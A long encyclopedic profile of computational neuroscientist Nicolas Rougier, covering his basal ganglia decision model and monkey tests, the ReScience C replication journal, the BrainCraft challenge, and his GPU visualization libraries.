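# Nicolas Rougier: computational neuroscientist, advocate of reproducible research and critic of AI hype

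## Career and research on how brains make decisions

Nicolas P. Rougier is a computational neuroscientist in Bordeaux. He writes theories of the brain as equations and programs and runs them to see what they predict. He is a director of research at Inria, France's national research institute for computer science and applied mathematics, and heads the Computational Neuroscience team at the Institute of Neurodegenerative Diseases (IMN). He and Konrad Hinsen founded ReScience C, a journal for replications of published computations. He also develops Python tools, writes free books for scientists, and often gives talks and interviews on the limits of artificial intelligence.

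### From Nancy to Bordeaux

Rougier studied in Nancy, in eastern France, earning an engineering degree at Telecom Nancy and a master's in computer science by 1996. Rougier completed a doctorate in 2000 with a thesis on models of memory for autonomous navigation, then spent two years in Boulder, Colorado, in the laboratory of Randall O'Reilly, who builds neural network models of cognition. Inria hired Rougier to a permanent post in Nancy in 2002. Rougier obtained the habilitation, the French qualification for directing doctoral research, in 2011 and moved to Inria's Bordeaux centre in 2013. Rougier became head of the IMN team in 2020 and director of research in 2021. Rougier's online résumé lists fifteen doctoral students, two of whom, Meropi Topalidou and Naomi Chaix-Eichel, led studies described below.

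Papers from Bordeaux list Rougier under Inria, IMN and LaBRI at once. Inria employs Rougier. IMN and the computer science laboratory LaBRI are *unités mixtes de recherche*, joint units that the national research agency CNRS runs with the University of Bordeaux and that include staff employed by other institutions. Inria also has its own smaller groups, called project teams. Rougier's team in Bordeaux was Mnemosyne, which models the brain's memory and decision systems.

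It is unclear whether Mnemosyne still operates in 2026. Rougier's résumé lists the post of vice-head as ongoing since 2020, but a later paragraph appears to include it among his former duties. The IMN staff page *Nicolas Rougier* lists only one team, Computational Neuroscience.

### What a computational model is

A researcher describing a theory in words can say that the front of the brain "keeps the rule in mind" without explaining how. To build a computational model, the researcher has to specify what keeps the rule, in what form, and how it got there, because otherwise the program will not run. Models like Rougier's consist of units, each representing a group of neurons. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength (the "weight") of its connection, adds up the results, and passes on a signal of its own. The model learns through changes in these weights.

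Rougier's early work in Boulder led to *Prefrontal Cortex and Flexible Cognitive Control: Rules Without Symbols*, which he published with Noelle, Braver, Cohen and O'Reilly in PNAS in 2005. People can apply a rule to a case they have never met, and the researchers built a network that could do this without having the rules programmed in. It combined mechanisms specific to the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, with training on a broad range of tasks. Together, these produced patterns of activity that worked like abstract rules and carried over to new tasks.

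Such a result shows that a mechanism is sufficient for an ability, but leaves open whether the brain uses it. Finding out requires deriving a prediction from the model and testing it on an animal. Rougier's best-documented work on decisions included this step.

### Two competitions for one choice

When animals first face a choice, they decide based on the rewards each option has given. After long practice, they respond to the familiar cue immediately, without deliberating, and persist for a while even when the reward has moved elsewhere. Many accounts describe control passing slowly from one brain system to another without explaining how. In *A Computational Model of Dual Competition between the Basal Ganglia and the Cortex*, Topalidou, Kase and colleagues (2019) propose a model in which both systems run all the time, learning side by side and competing over each movement, so the brain needs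 no switch. The journal eNeuro published the article online in December 2018, with Rougier as last author.

The task is a two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Two shapes appear at two of four positions on a screen. One is rewarded on 75% of the occasions it is chosen and the other on 25%, and the player has to learn which is which by trial and error. Choosing a shape and moving towards a position are separate processes, so the model has a cognitive circuit for the shape and a motor circuit for the direction. An associative circuit registers which shape is where. Without it, the model could not distinguish a screen with the circle up and the square on the left from one with the two swapped. The reward depends only on the movement, so if the cognitive circuit selects the circle while the motor circuit selects the square's position, the square counts as the choice.

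The cognitive and motor circuits are loops. Signals run from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions and learn from reward. They return to the cortex through the thalamus, a relay station. (This is standard anatomy, as in the textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*.) The exit from the basal ganglia is the internal globus pallidus, or GPi, and it acts as a brake, since its neurons inhibit the thalamus. The cortex reaches the brake by two routes:

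- **Direct pathway.** The cortex excites the striatum, the striatum inhibits the GPi, and the brake loosens. More excitation then returns to the same option in the cortex, so this route amplifies whatever is already active.
- **Hyperdirect pathway.** The cortex excites the subthalamic nucleus, which excites the GPi and tightens the brake. The effect spreads over all the options in the circuit.

When two options start with equal activity, random noise gives one slightly more. The direct pathway feeds this advantage back to that option alone, while the hyperdirect pathway suppresses both, so the gap grows until one option wins.

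A separate competition takes place within the cortex, where units excite themselves and their near neighbours and inhibit more distant ones, again leaving one winner. In a simulated trial, the network settles for half a second before the shapes appear as extra input. A decision counts as made once the firing rates of the two competing motor groups in the cortex differ by 40 spikes per second.

Topalidou and colleagues disabled each contest in turn. The basal ganglia still produced a choice when the connections between cortical units were off, and the cortex still produced one, more slowly, when the GPi's output was cut. The full model was fastest when both contests favoured the same option and slower when they favoured different ones.

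### How the two systems learn

The basal ganglia learn by reinforcement, that is, from the difference between the reward that came and the reward expected. Each cue *i* has an estimated value Vᵢ. After a choice earns a reward R of 1 or 0, the program calculates a reward prediction error (RPE) and corrects the estimate:

RPE = R − Vᵢ

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + 0.025 × RPE

The error also changes the weight of the connection from the cognitive cortex to the striatum. Here U is a unit's output, "pre" marks the sending unit and "post" the receiving one:

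ΔW = 0.050 × RPE × U(post), if RPE is positive

ΔW = 0.030 × RPE × U(post), if RPE is negative

The cortex learns by a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, regardless of reward.

ΔW = 0.005 × U(pre) × U(post)

A last formula keeps every weight between 0.25 and 0.75, by shrinking the step as a weight nears either limit:

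W ← W + ΔW × (0.75 − W) × (W − 0.25)

In an example trial, the model chooses shape A, whose estimated value is 0.5. All weights start at about 0.5. The example sets each active unit's output to 1 for simplicity, but real steps depend on the firing rates. If the choice is rewarded, the prediction error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The raw change in the striatal weight is then 0.050 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.025, which the limiting formula multiplies by 0.25 × 0.25 to give about 0.0016.

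| After one choice of A | A pays | A does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Estimated value of A | 0.5125 | 0.4875 |
| Weight, cortex to striatum | 0.5016 | 0.4991 |
| Weight, cortex to cortex | 0.5003 | 0.5003 |

In the bottom row, which is the key to the model, the cortical connection strengthens by the same amount whether or not A was rewarded. The cortex therefore learns only how often the animal has made each choice. But the basal ganglia, which track reward, dominate early on and steer the animal towards the better shape. The animal then chooses that shape more often, so the cortex comes to prefer it without registering its value. After enough repetitions the choice is a habit, and the cortex can make it alone.

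A system that learns from frequency should also be slow to respond to a change. Two posters present earlier work on this idea. In one, *The Formation of Habits* (2015), Topalidou, Piron and colleagues swapped the reward probabilities after long training. The model kept choosing the formerly better shape for some time. If the training had not been too extensive, it then recovered and the goal-directed choice prevailed.

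### Testing the model on monkeys

A clinical puzzle motivated the model. Surgeons destroy part of the GPi, or disrupt it with electrical stimulation, to treat dystonia (involuntary muscle contractions), Tourette's syndrome and other conditions. If the basal ganglia govern both deliberate and routine behaviour, disrupting their output should severely impair both, but clinicians had reported no severe impairment of either.

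Piron, Kase and colleagues (2016), in *The globus pallidus pars interna in goal-oriented and routine behaviors*, trained two monkeys on the bandit task to find out why. Some blocks of trials used a familiar pair of shapes, and others used a new pair. Before each session, the researchers injected the GPi on both sides with either muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, or harmless saline. Each monkey did ten sessions with muscimol and ten with saline. In the other 2015 poster, *The Formation of Habits*, Topalidou, Piron and colleagues (2015) report that after saline the monkeys chose the better familiar shape on 99.4% of trials. With new shapes, they improved from 53.8% over the first 25 trials to 93.0% over the last 25. Under muscimol, the monkeys still chose correctly between familiar shapes, though more slowly, but they chose at random between new shapes throughout.

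We would expect this pattern if the cortex stores habits but needs the basal ganglia to acquire them. This explanation also resolves the clinical puzzle, because everyday routines would survive the surgery. Piron and colleagues predict that such patients should have trouble making complex decisions and learning new goal-directed behaviour, which an examination of ordinary movement could miss.

The monkeys' behaviour is stronger evidence for the model if the model predicted it than if the model was adjusted to fit it, and the published accounts differ on which happened. Piron and colleagues write that they reproduced their data by adding cortical competition and Hebbian learning to an older model of the same loops (the one whose replication led Rougier towards ReScience). Topalidou and colleagues later describe the same result as a prediction that the experiment confirmed.

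The later article reports a cleaner test. Cutting the GPi's output stops the basal ganglia from influencing choices, but in the model the striatum keeps receiving reward signals. It should therefore learn which shape is better even while the animal's choices look random, and the animal should favour that shape as soon as the output returns. Topalidou and colleagues gave two female macaques 60 trials with a new pair of shapes under muscimol, and the next day 60 trials with the same pair under saline. They repeated this over twelve sessions, seven with one animal and five with the other.

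On the muscimol day, the monkeys chose the better shape on 43% of the first ten trials and 49% of the last ten, no different from chance. On the saline day, they started at 67%. The corresponding figures from twelve runs of the model were 41%, 53% and 72%. The monkeys also started significantly better on the saline day than in a control condition where they saw a new pair under saline, so the drug wearing off does not fully explain the result.

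The results match the model's unusual prediction well, but they come from two animals. They establish that the value of the shapes was stored somewhere the drug did not reach. The model places this memory in the striatum, but the experiment does not locate it. Topalidou and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the cortex makes the choice when the GPi is silent. They can cite a 2012 study of Bengalese finches for support, in which Charlesworth, Warren and Brainard found that a circuit through the basal ganglia contributes to learning a song skill even while experimenters block its influence on the singing.

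The model omits a good deal of known anatomy, including the indirect pathway, another route through the basal ganglia, and the external globus pallidus, which lies on that route. Only two sets of connections change with learning, both in the cognitive circuit, although Topalidou and colleagues think learning probably happens elsewhere too. The model computes the reward signal, which in the brain depends on dopamine neurons, with a single subtraction. There is also another possible explanation for why old habits survive damage to the GPi. A 2014 model by Schroll, Vitay and Hamker gets a similar result from learned connections between the cortex and the thalamus, without competition inside the cortex, though they did not test whether it learns covertly.

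Rougier and two Bordeaux colleagues drew a wider theory from these results in *A Natural History of Skills* (Boraud, Leblois and Rougier, 2019). They propose that the evolutionarily old loop through the basal ganglia does the slow, reward-driven evaluation and trains the cortex, which then supplies the fast automatic response. This reverses a popular picture, which goes back to Paul MacLean's "triune brain", of a reasoning cortex in command of older, more primitive structures. The three researchers tie automatic skill to a specialised cortex-like structure that evolved separately in mammals and birds, and perhaps in some fish. If they are right, salamanders, which lack such a structure, should learn from reward but never form strong habits. Boraud and colleagues had just begun an experiment to test this.

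### Social rank and risk

The most recent monkey study Rougier co-authored, *Social hierarchy influences monkeys' risky decisions* (Chaix-Eichel, Guerillon and colleagues, March 2026), analysed 1,380,190 gambles by 18 Tonkean macaques without modelling neurons. The monkeys live in a wooded park at the University of Strasbourg's primate centre and could use touchscreen machines whenever they liked. In each trial, a monkey started with three tokens and chose between two pie charts showing the odds of gaining or losing up to three tokens. It then received juice in proportion to the tokens it had left.

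The machines also recorded rank. Whenever one monkey pushed another off a screen, the researchers updated both animals' Elo ratings, the scoring system used in chess. They then divided each monkey's record into periods of 1,500 decisions and fitted the equations of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people's gambling choices depart from simply picking the highest average payoff. In these equations, a gain of *x* tokens has a subjective value of *x* to the power 1 − ρ₊, and a loss of *x* tokens has a subjective value of −λ times *x* to the power 1 + ρ₋.

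The averages were ρ₊ = 0.18, ρ₋ = −0.51 and λ = 2.99. With these values, the formulas make two tokens worth about 1.76 times as much as one, and losing two about 1.41 times as bad as losing one. So the monkeys on the whole avoided risk when they could gain tokens and sought it when they could lose them. A one-token loss weighed about three times as much as a one-token gain.

When choosing between possible gains, monkeys at the top and bottom of the hierarchy avoided risk, while those in the middle took it. The middle-ranking monkeys also weighed losses more heavily. Risk-taking over losses showed no reliable relation to rank. Chaix-Eichel and colleagues suggest that middle-ranking monkeys differ because they can't predict how their next conflict will go, as those at either end can.

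The large number of trials makes the measurements precise, but the comparison rests on 18 monkeys in one group, and nobody manipulated their rank. Chaix-Eichel and colleagues argue that risk attitudes follow social position and are not fixed traits, because changes in rank came before changes in risk-taking. They also note that each monkey passed through only a limited range of ranks. The full curve from bottom to top therefore combines data from different individuals, and differences in temperament could explain part of it. The more a monkey practised gambling, the less it avoided risk over gains.

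### BrainCraft

On July 1, 2025, Rougier posted a challenge to other modellers on a computational neuroscience mailing list. In *What can you do with 1000 neurons?*, Rougier (2025) observed that many models account for particular sets of data on decision-making, and asked whether any of them could be made to solve an actual decision task. In the challenge's rules, *braincraft*, Rougier complained that the usual model of a brain structure is a handful of over-engineered neurons with abstract inputs and outputs, and that decades of such work have not produced a working miniature brain. The dual competition model fits this description fairly well, because its "circle" is a current that the programmer switches on.

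In BrainCraft a simulated robot moves through a small maze at constant speed and loses energy with every step. It has 64 distance sensors, 64 colour sensors (unused in the opening task), a bump detector and an energy gauge. An entrant supplies a network of at most 1,000 neurons, which can only steer, by up to five degrees per step. Its state X follows from its previous state and the sensor input I:

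X(t+1) = (1 − λ) X(t) + λ f(W X(t) + W_in I(t))

Here λ sets how fast old activity fades, and f limits the response. This λ is unrelated to the one in the gambling study. Training may take no more than 100 seconds on an ordinary laptop, and the program supplies no reward signal during testing. The score is the average distance covered before the energy runs out, taken over ten runs. Rougier relates the set-up to embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on a body that senses and acts. In *The 1,000 neuron challenge*, a January 2026 column for the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, Stafford contrasts it with the direction of generative AI.

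In the opening task, the robot has to find a single energy source, to the left or the right, and keep returning to it. Rougier scored 15.00 by steering the robot by hand, and a random program scored 1.46. The best entry reached 14.71 with weights that its two authors set by hand, and a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects networks, reached 12.70. Under the published constants, a robot that never hit a wall and never fed would take 1,000 steps of 0.01 and score 10, so avoiding walls accounts for much of a respectable score. One entrant used the optimal strategy, and Rougier reported in *What can you do with 1000 neurons?* that it took only 22 neurons.

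The next task adds coloured walls that mark which way is open and which is a dead end. Rougier had guessed that it might be easier, but it was still unsolved when he opened a third task on January 4 (Rougier, 2026, *What can you do with 1000 neurons?*). By March, the leaderboard still showed only his own two reference runs.

In the third task, which is the closest to the bandit experiments, the robot should sample and compare two sources of different quality. But a design error, which Rougier acknowledges in the rules, lets the robot skip the comparison by circling the outer ring of the maze. A program that follows the wall scored 15.14, slightly more than the 15.00 Rougier scored by hand, so a high score on this task is not evidence that a network has learned to tell which source is better.

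## Replicating published models and running old code

The dual competition model grew out of an attempt to get someone else's program running. In 2013, Guthrie, Leblois, Garenne and Boraud published a simulation of the basal ganglia that chose a cue and a movement together. Topalidou and Rougier, who had just moved to Bordeaux, needed it for work with the neurobiologists there. But Rougier, Hinsen and colleagues (2017) recount in *Sustainable computational science* that its programmer had left the laboratory a few months earlier.

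### Rebuilding a model from its article

Topalidou, Leblois and colleagues (2015) report in *A long journey into reproducible computational neuroscience* that the original authors sent them the source code, 6,000 lines of Delphi, a version of Pascal. It would not compile because it relied on packages that the team could not find in any repository. The team could not start again from the published article either, because it contained factual errors and some of the information they needed was ambiguous or missing.

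*ReScience*, a set of slides by Hinsen and Rougier (2021), lists further faults in the code. It had no version control to record successive changes. The calculations were mixed with the code for the graphical interface, the settings were spread across several configuration files, and the program saved no data. In a poster, *Reproduction of the dynamic decision switch*, Topalidou, Leblois and colleagues (2015) write that they still could not understand the model after reading the source code. They needed a working copy of the program and conversations with its authors, two of whom, Boraud and Leblois, joined the effort.

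The rewrite took about three months according to the commentary, or two according to the poster. The new version had about 200 lines of Python. Comparing the two programs by length slightly favors Python, since the old code included a graphical interface and the new code relies for much of its work on DANA, Rougier's own library for simulating networks. More usefully, a reader can follow the new version from top to bottom. Topalidou, Leblois and colleagues published it as a notebook, a document that mixes text with code the reader can run. The notebook lists every constant by name and fixes the random numbers so that each run is the same. It also includes a warning that the function for adding noise also stops activity from falling below zero, which someone working from the equations alone could easily miss.

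The rewritten model reproduced the results in the 2013 article, and Topalidou and colleagues state that any researcher can now run it and get the same results. The problems were therefore in the article's description and the code. In August 2015 the rewrite became the first article in ReScience, as Topalidou and Rougier (2015), in *[Re] Interaction between cognitive and motor cortico-basal ganglia loops during decision making*.

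### Reproduction and replication

Rougier and colleagues use "reproduce" to mean running the same software on the same data and getting the same result. They use "replicate" to mean writing new software from the published description and getting results an expert would accept as equivalent.

A successful reproduction shows that the researchers recorded what they did. It rules out slips such as a mistyped parameter in the article, but a program with a mistake will give the same wrong answer every time. Replication is a harder test, because two teams working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. A successful replication also shows that the second team could understand the first team's description. Finding out why a replication failed is very difficult without the original code, so Rougier and colleagues want work to be both reproducible and replicable.

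These words have caused much confusion, some of it in Rougier's own papers. The Bordeaux rewrite was a replication by this definition, but the 2015 commentary calls it a reproduction. Guest and Rougier (2016), in *What is computational reproducibility?*, call a model "replicable" if its original code runs, nearly the reverse of the later usage. Economists mostly say "replicate" for everything, according to *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018).

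### Five requirements and a ten-step walk

In *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate*, Benureau and Rougier (2017) use a random walk to show that even a program of half a dozen lines can go wrong in most of these ways. The program starts at 0, adds or subtracts 1 at random ten times, and prints its position after each step.

The program stops with an error on current versions of Python because it uses the print statement and the xrange function, which exist only in Python 2. To make it *re-runnable*, Benureau and Rougier switch to the Python 3 equivalents and add a comment naming the version they tested. They consider the comment the crucial part because nobody can write future-proof code, but a reader who knows the original set-up can often rebuild it.

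The program now runs, but it prints a different walk each time. Computers generate "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. Benureau and Rougier set the seed to 1, which makes the program *repeatable*, and save the output to a file, since people comparing numbers by eye miss differences. But the result from a single seed can be misleading. With seed 439, all ten steps go up, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening, so any conclusion should hold over many seeds.

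Even with the seed fixed at 1, the walk depends on the version of Python:

| Python version | Positions |
|---|---|
| 2.7 to 3.2 | −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0, −1, −2 |
| 3.3 to 3.6 | −1, −2, −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 |

The cause is a change in Python's random number tools between versions 3.2 and 3.3. To make the result *reproducible*, Benureau and Rougier draw a number between −1 and +1 and use its sign, because the function that draws it behaves the same way in all these versions. Similar changes could happen elsewhere, so the program also saves the seed, the date, the exact version of Python and the version of the code alongside the results. It stops if the code contains unrecorded changes, and it begins by checking that seed 42 gives a known walk. According to a comment in a later listing, this check will fail on Python 3.2 and earlier, but the article's text implies the opposite. To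 help other researchers find the code, Benureau and Rougier recommend putting it in a scientific archive with a permanent identifier, because a GitHub page can move or vanish.

So far, anyone who wants a longer walk has to edit the program. In the *reusable* version, the number of steps, the starting point, the step size and the seed become named settings, each with an explanation. Comments should also record why the author chose a value, since the code shows only the value itself. Benureau and Rougier treat reusability as desirable but not strictly necessary.

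For the walk to be *replicable*, someone else must be able to rebuild it from a written description. Benureau and Rougier give a description that an article might contain, in which the Mersenne Twister, a standard random number generator, starts from seed 1 and the sign of a random number between −1 and +1 gives each step. A reader who follows it using NumPy, Python's usual numerical library, gets a different walk, because NumPy has the same generator but turns the seed into a different internal state. To recover the original walk, Benureau and Rougier have to copy the generator's state from Python to NumPy, which they can do only because they know how the original program worked. The description also omits the starting position and whether it counts as the first point of the walk.

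Few replications need to match the original results exactly, but discrepancies are easier to trace when an exact match is possible. Benureau and Rougier conclude that journals should require code to be at least reproducible and that referees should check it. Their example is an easy case because it uses no data and takes almost no time to run. They concede that some complex parallel computations can't be made to repeat exactly.

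### How ReScience works

Rougier and Konrad Hinsen, a biophysicist at CNRS in Orléans, launched ReScience in September 2015. To their knowledge, no major journal accepted replications of computational work. They later wrote a comic dialogue about the problem, in which Elsevier, Springer, Wiley and Frontiers each turn them away.

The journal runs on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Authors send in their program with an article explaining it, and an editor publicly assigns two reviewers, who download the program and run it. Anyone with a GitHub account can read the discussion and join in. In one early case, a reviewer suggested asking the original study's author for permission to reuse an image, and that author joined the discussion and gave permission.

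Rougier and colleagues require both reviewers of a successful replication to get the program to run, obtain the results in the new article, and judge them close enough to the original ones. Novelty and importance are not criteria. If a replication fails, the editors try to contact the original authors and invite the community to look for mistakes in the new code before accepting that the original result is at fault.

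ReScience C, as the journal is now called, charges neither authors nor readers, and its editors and reviewers are volunteers. It bars code that needs proprietary software such as MATLAB, because some readers could not afford the software. GitHub is a private company that could close or change its terms, so the editors deposit accepted articles and code in Zenodo, a publicly funded archive.

Under the journal's rules, authors may not replicate their own research or that of close collaborators, since people tend to repeat their own mistakes. They should also work from the published article alone, or explain why they did not. The journal's first article fits these rules badly, because Topalidou and Rougier had the original program and help from two of its authors. Their replication is good evidence that the basal ganglia model works, but it does little to show that a stranger could have rebuilt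 it, and the 2015 commentary makes clear that this was not possible.

By 2019 the journal had published around 25 articles, and that year Hinsen and Rougier revised its workflow and renamed it ReScience C. Authors had been submitting work as a "pull request", GitHub's term for a proposed change to a shared project, which made every article look like a change to a single large program. They now open a discussion thread instead. Labels in the titles distinguish replications (Re) from reproductions (Rp), and a negation sign marks a failed attempt.

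In January 2026 the contents page of ReScience C listed 220 items, including 213 replications and reproductions. Of these 213, 129 appeared in special issues for machine learning reproducibility challenges, 22 belong to the challenge on old code described below, and 62 appeared in ordinary issues. The ordinary issues contain four articles dated 2023, none dated 2024 and six dated 2025.

None of the 62 ordinary articles is marked as a failed replication, and only six of the 129 from machine learning are. Published computations must fail more often than this. Rougier and colleagues noticed the same bias in 2017, when every replication in the journal had succeeded. They explained that researchers are reluctant to publish failures even when they can prove the original wrong, and that young researchers take a professional risk when they contradict a senior colleague. The journal also counts partial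 replications as successes.

### The Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge

Hinsen and Rougier also turned from other people's models to researchers' own old programs. New tools were meant to make computations reproducible, but nobody knew how long that reproducibility would last. *Challenge to test reproducibility of old computer code* (Hinsen and Rougier, 2019), a letter to Nature, invited scientists to find out by running code from papers they had published at least ten years before.

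Entrants to ReScience's Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge needed a scientific article from before 2010 whose results came from code. They had to find the original program, even if they had since written a better version, and get it running on a modern computer with as few changes as possible. They then submitted a report on what this took for open review. People who had lost their code could enter if they had a good story about it. The organizers expected most entrants to fail.

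Jeffrey Perkel reported in Nature on August 24, 2020 that 35 researchers had proposed 43 articles and written 28 reports. Thirteen reports had passed review by then, and 11 of them described a success. The special issue now contains 22 reports, the latest from 2023, and only two are marked as failures. One concerns a calculation in astronomy. The other is by Hinsen, who could not reproduce a Fortran program for the drag on clusters of spheres but succeeded with a second entry, in Python. The programs were written in at least ten languages.

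Rougier wrote in Slashdot's *Will Your Code Run Ten Years From Now?* (2020), "Most participants managed to run it, but it was not without pain." The organizers had warned entrants that they might have to find missing libraries, reinstall an old compiler or downgrade their whole system, and might no longer remember how to start their own program. Rougier and colleagues say the most frequent obstacles to reproduction in general are lost software or data, the lack of a similar enough computer set-up, and inadequate instructions. Numerical programs have a further problem, because different compilers can handle decimal arithmetic slightly differently.

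Rougier entered LOUPE, a program he had written for the Apple II 32 years earlier, and ran it on a vintage Apple IIe. He found this instructive about the "dependencies hell" of modern software, in which a program needs libraries that need other libraries, and all of them keep changing. LOUPE is written in Applesoft Basic, a language built into the machine, so running it depended on the computer itself surviving.

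The success rate does not describe science at large, because the entrants volunteered, ran code they had written themselves, and chose which article to revive. Broman (2020), in *ten year reproducibility challenge*, picked a 2003 genetics paper partly because its analyses seemed compact and not too time-consuming. Researchers also put forward 43 articles, but only 22 reports were published. If some entrants dropped out because they could not find or run their code, the published reports overstate how often old programs still work.

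Studies by outsiders report worse results. Christian Collberg's team looked for the code behind 402 computer science papers. According to figures quoted by Hinsen and Rougier, the team built it within half an hour for 32.3% of the papers, and for 48.3% when they allowed more effort. Rougier and colleagues cite a lower tally from the same project, 102 papers out of 515. None of these figures depends on whether the programs gave the published results. Lin and Zhang (2020) went back to a 2015 challenge in which researchers had packaged search-engine experiments for others to repeat. Four years later, they could not replicate most of the runs. This failure, in code meant to be reproducible, supports Hinsen and Rougier's doubts about how long such packages last.

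### Who pays for checking code

Journals already struggle to find referees, and many referees would refuse to spend time reading and running code. Rougier and Hinsen conceded this in the title of a 2018 letter to Nature, *Code reviewing puts extra demands on referees*. In ReScience's first two years, a review took about 100 days on average and ran to some 50 comments.

Leaving code unchecked also creates work, but for other people. Topalidou and Rougier spent three months on a single model, and any other laboratory that wanted to use it would have had to do the same work. Viejo, Girard and Khamassi, who published an early replication in ReScience, told Rougier and colleagues that they had master's students replicate models every year. Because they had nowhere to publish the results, what they learned about which models worked stayed within their laboratory.

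Some ReScience articles passed review but were later hard for other people to run, because their authors and reviewers had the same libraries installed and did not notice that the program depended on them. The editors could have asked for everything to work on a standard virtual machine, a simulated computer that is identical for everyone, but they feared the extra work would discourage authors.

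The objection has some force against reviews as thorough as ReScience's, which volunteers would struggle to provide for every journal. It has much less force against the narrower check that Benureau and Rougier want, which is whether the code runs and gives the published result. The editors of ReScience C write that in an ideal world this check would happen automatically before publication.

Rougier and colleagues also sketched a more demanding scheme, CoScience, in which a second group would replicate a result before publication and both groups would sign the article. If the replication failed and nobody could fix the work, the article would not be published. Rougier and his colleagues thought researchers under pressure to publish were very unlikely to agree to this.

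Benureau and Rougier doubted that articles like their own would change much while researchers had so little incentive to prepare code for others. In October 2025, Rougier and nine colleagues returned to the problem in Nature with *Stop treating code like an afterthought: record, share and value it*. Researchers can record and share code on their own, but whether it is valued depends largely on the people who hire, promote and fund them. In March 2026 the journal Scientific Data published *CODE beyond FAIR*, whose title refers to the principle that research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

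Rougier wrote *Vers une recherche reproductible* ("Towards reproducible research") in 2019 with Desquilbet, Granger and three others. He also belongs to the French Reproducible Research Network, which has brought together about 350 people from at least 30 disciplines since 2021 to compare their methods. He sits on France's national open-science panel for software and on the advisory board of Ofis, the French office for research integrity.

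## Python tools, figures and open books

DANA, the simulation library behind the rewritten decision model, is one of many tools Rougier has written for other scientists. Most of the others are for scientific visualization, the display of data in graphs and images. In *Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures*, Rougier, Droettboom and Bourne (2014) prefer to define it as "a graphical interface between people and data", because two people can read the same plot of the same numbers very differently.

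### Drawing millions of points

Matplotlib, the usual Python library for graphs, uses the computer's main processor to draw. That suits a figure for an article, which the program draws once. But when a researcher zooms and pans through a recording with millions of points, the program has to redraw them many times a second. Campagnola, Klein and colleagues (2015) write in *VisPy* that demand for faster, interactive tools grew as datasets did.

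A graphics processing unit (GPU) is good at this work because it runs the same small program, a "shader", on many points or pixels at once. Data that doesn't change has to be copied to the GPU's memory only once. Programmers can control the GPU through an interface such as OpenGL, which became much more flexible in 2004, but also much harder to use. Rougier (2018) shows in *Python & OpenGL for Scientific Visualization* that to draw even one red square, a programmer has to write two shaders, compile and link them, reserve memory on the GPU, and specify where each number sits in that memory.

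Rougier's library Glumpy reduces most of this to a few lines. The programmer still writes the shaders but keeps the data in NumPy arrays, and Glumpy automatically copies any changes to the GPU. It comes with more than 100 examples, including maps and fluid simulations.

VisPy began when four developers pooled their work on separate libraries: Luke Campagnola (PyQtGraph), Almar Klein (Visvis), Cyrille Rossant (Galry) and Rougier (Glumpy). Its high-level interface spares users much of the GPU programming. Rougier says he teaches with Glumpy because VisPy tends to hide the internals and because he wrote Glumpy.

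Rougier wrote Freetype-GL, a C library for displaying text. Drawing each letter from its outline would be slow, so the library stores images of the letters in a single picture on the GPU and copies them from there.

Of the three, only VisPy is clearly under active development in 2026. David Hoese now leads the project, which has had grants from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. The package page VisPy (2026) dates version 0.17.0 to September 8 but still classes the software as alpha, an early stage of development. Glumpy's latest release, 1.2.1, was already more than two years old in March 2026, according to *glumpy*, a page on the open-source package tracker Ecosyste.ms. Open Hub's *freetype-gl* rated activity on Freetype-GL as very low in June 2026.

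Rougier has also worked with Rossant on Datoviz, a library that uses Vulkan, a newer and lower-level interface to the GPU. They described it in a 2021 article.

### Smooth lines from distances

A screen is a grid of square pixels, so a slanting line looks like a staircase unless the program softens its edges. Antialiasing does this by making the pixels along the edge partly transparent. Rougier calls the lines that OpenGL draws by itself "ugly".

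Rougier (2013), in *Shader-Based Antialiased, Dashed, Stroked Polylines*, builds a line from A to B out of two triangles, which form a rectangle slightly larger than the line. Each corner has two coordinates: *u*, the position along the line, and *v*, the distance to one side of it. The GPU interpolates between the corners to get the values for every pixel inside. In the body of the line, a pixel's distance from the centre is then simply |v|, and the shader turns this distance into an opacity. With *w* for the width of the line and *a* for the width of the smoothing:

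t = w/2 − a

opacity = 1, if |v| < t

opacity = exp(−((|v| − t)/a)²), otherwise

For a line 6 pixels wide with *a* set to 1 pixel, t = 3 − 1 = 2. A pixel whose centre lies 2.5 pixels from the middle of the line has an opacity of exp(−(0.5)²) = exp(−0.25), or about 0.78. If the line is black and the page white, the pixel is dark grey, a mixture of 78% black and 22% white.

| Distance from the middle of the line | Opacity |
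|---|---|
| 1.5 pixels | 100% |
| 2.5 pixels | 78% |
| 3 pixels (the nominal edge) | 37% |
| 3.5 pixels | 11% |
| 4.5 pixels | 0.2% |

Rougier makes the rectangle w + 2.5a wide, rounded up to a whole pixel. Here that is 9 pixels, or 4.5 on each side of the center, where the line has faded so much that the cut is invisible.

The shader measures distance differently at the ends of the line. For a round end, it uses the straight-line distance from the endpoint, √(dx² + dy²), where dx is how far the pixel lies beyond the end and dy is how far it lies to the side. A pixel 1.5 beyond and 2 to the side is 2.5 from the endpoint, so it also gets an opacity of 78%. For a square end, the shader uses the larger of dx and dy instead.

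Chan and Durand had published a similar method for solid lines in 2005, and Rougier's main addition was dashes. Programs usually cut every dash into triangles on the main processor and have to repeat this whenever the pattern changes. Rougier instead stores the pattern in a small GPU table he calls a dash atlas. For each position within one repeat of the pattern, the table gives the point on a dash from which to measure. The shader looks up that point, calculates the distance and applies the same opacity formula, so pixels well inside a gap stay blank. A program can then change the thickness or move the dashes without building new triangles. Drawing software needs this for the moving dashed outline around a selected object.

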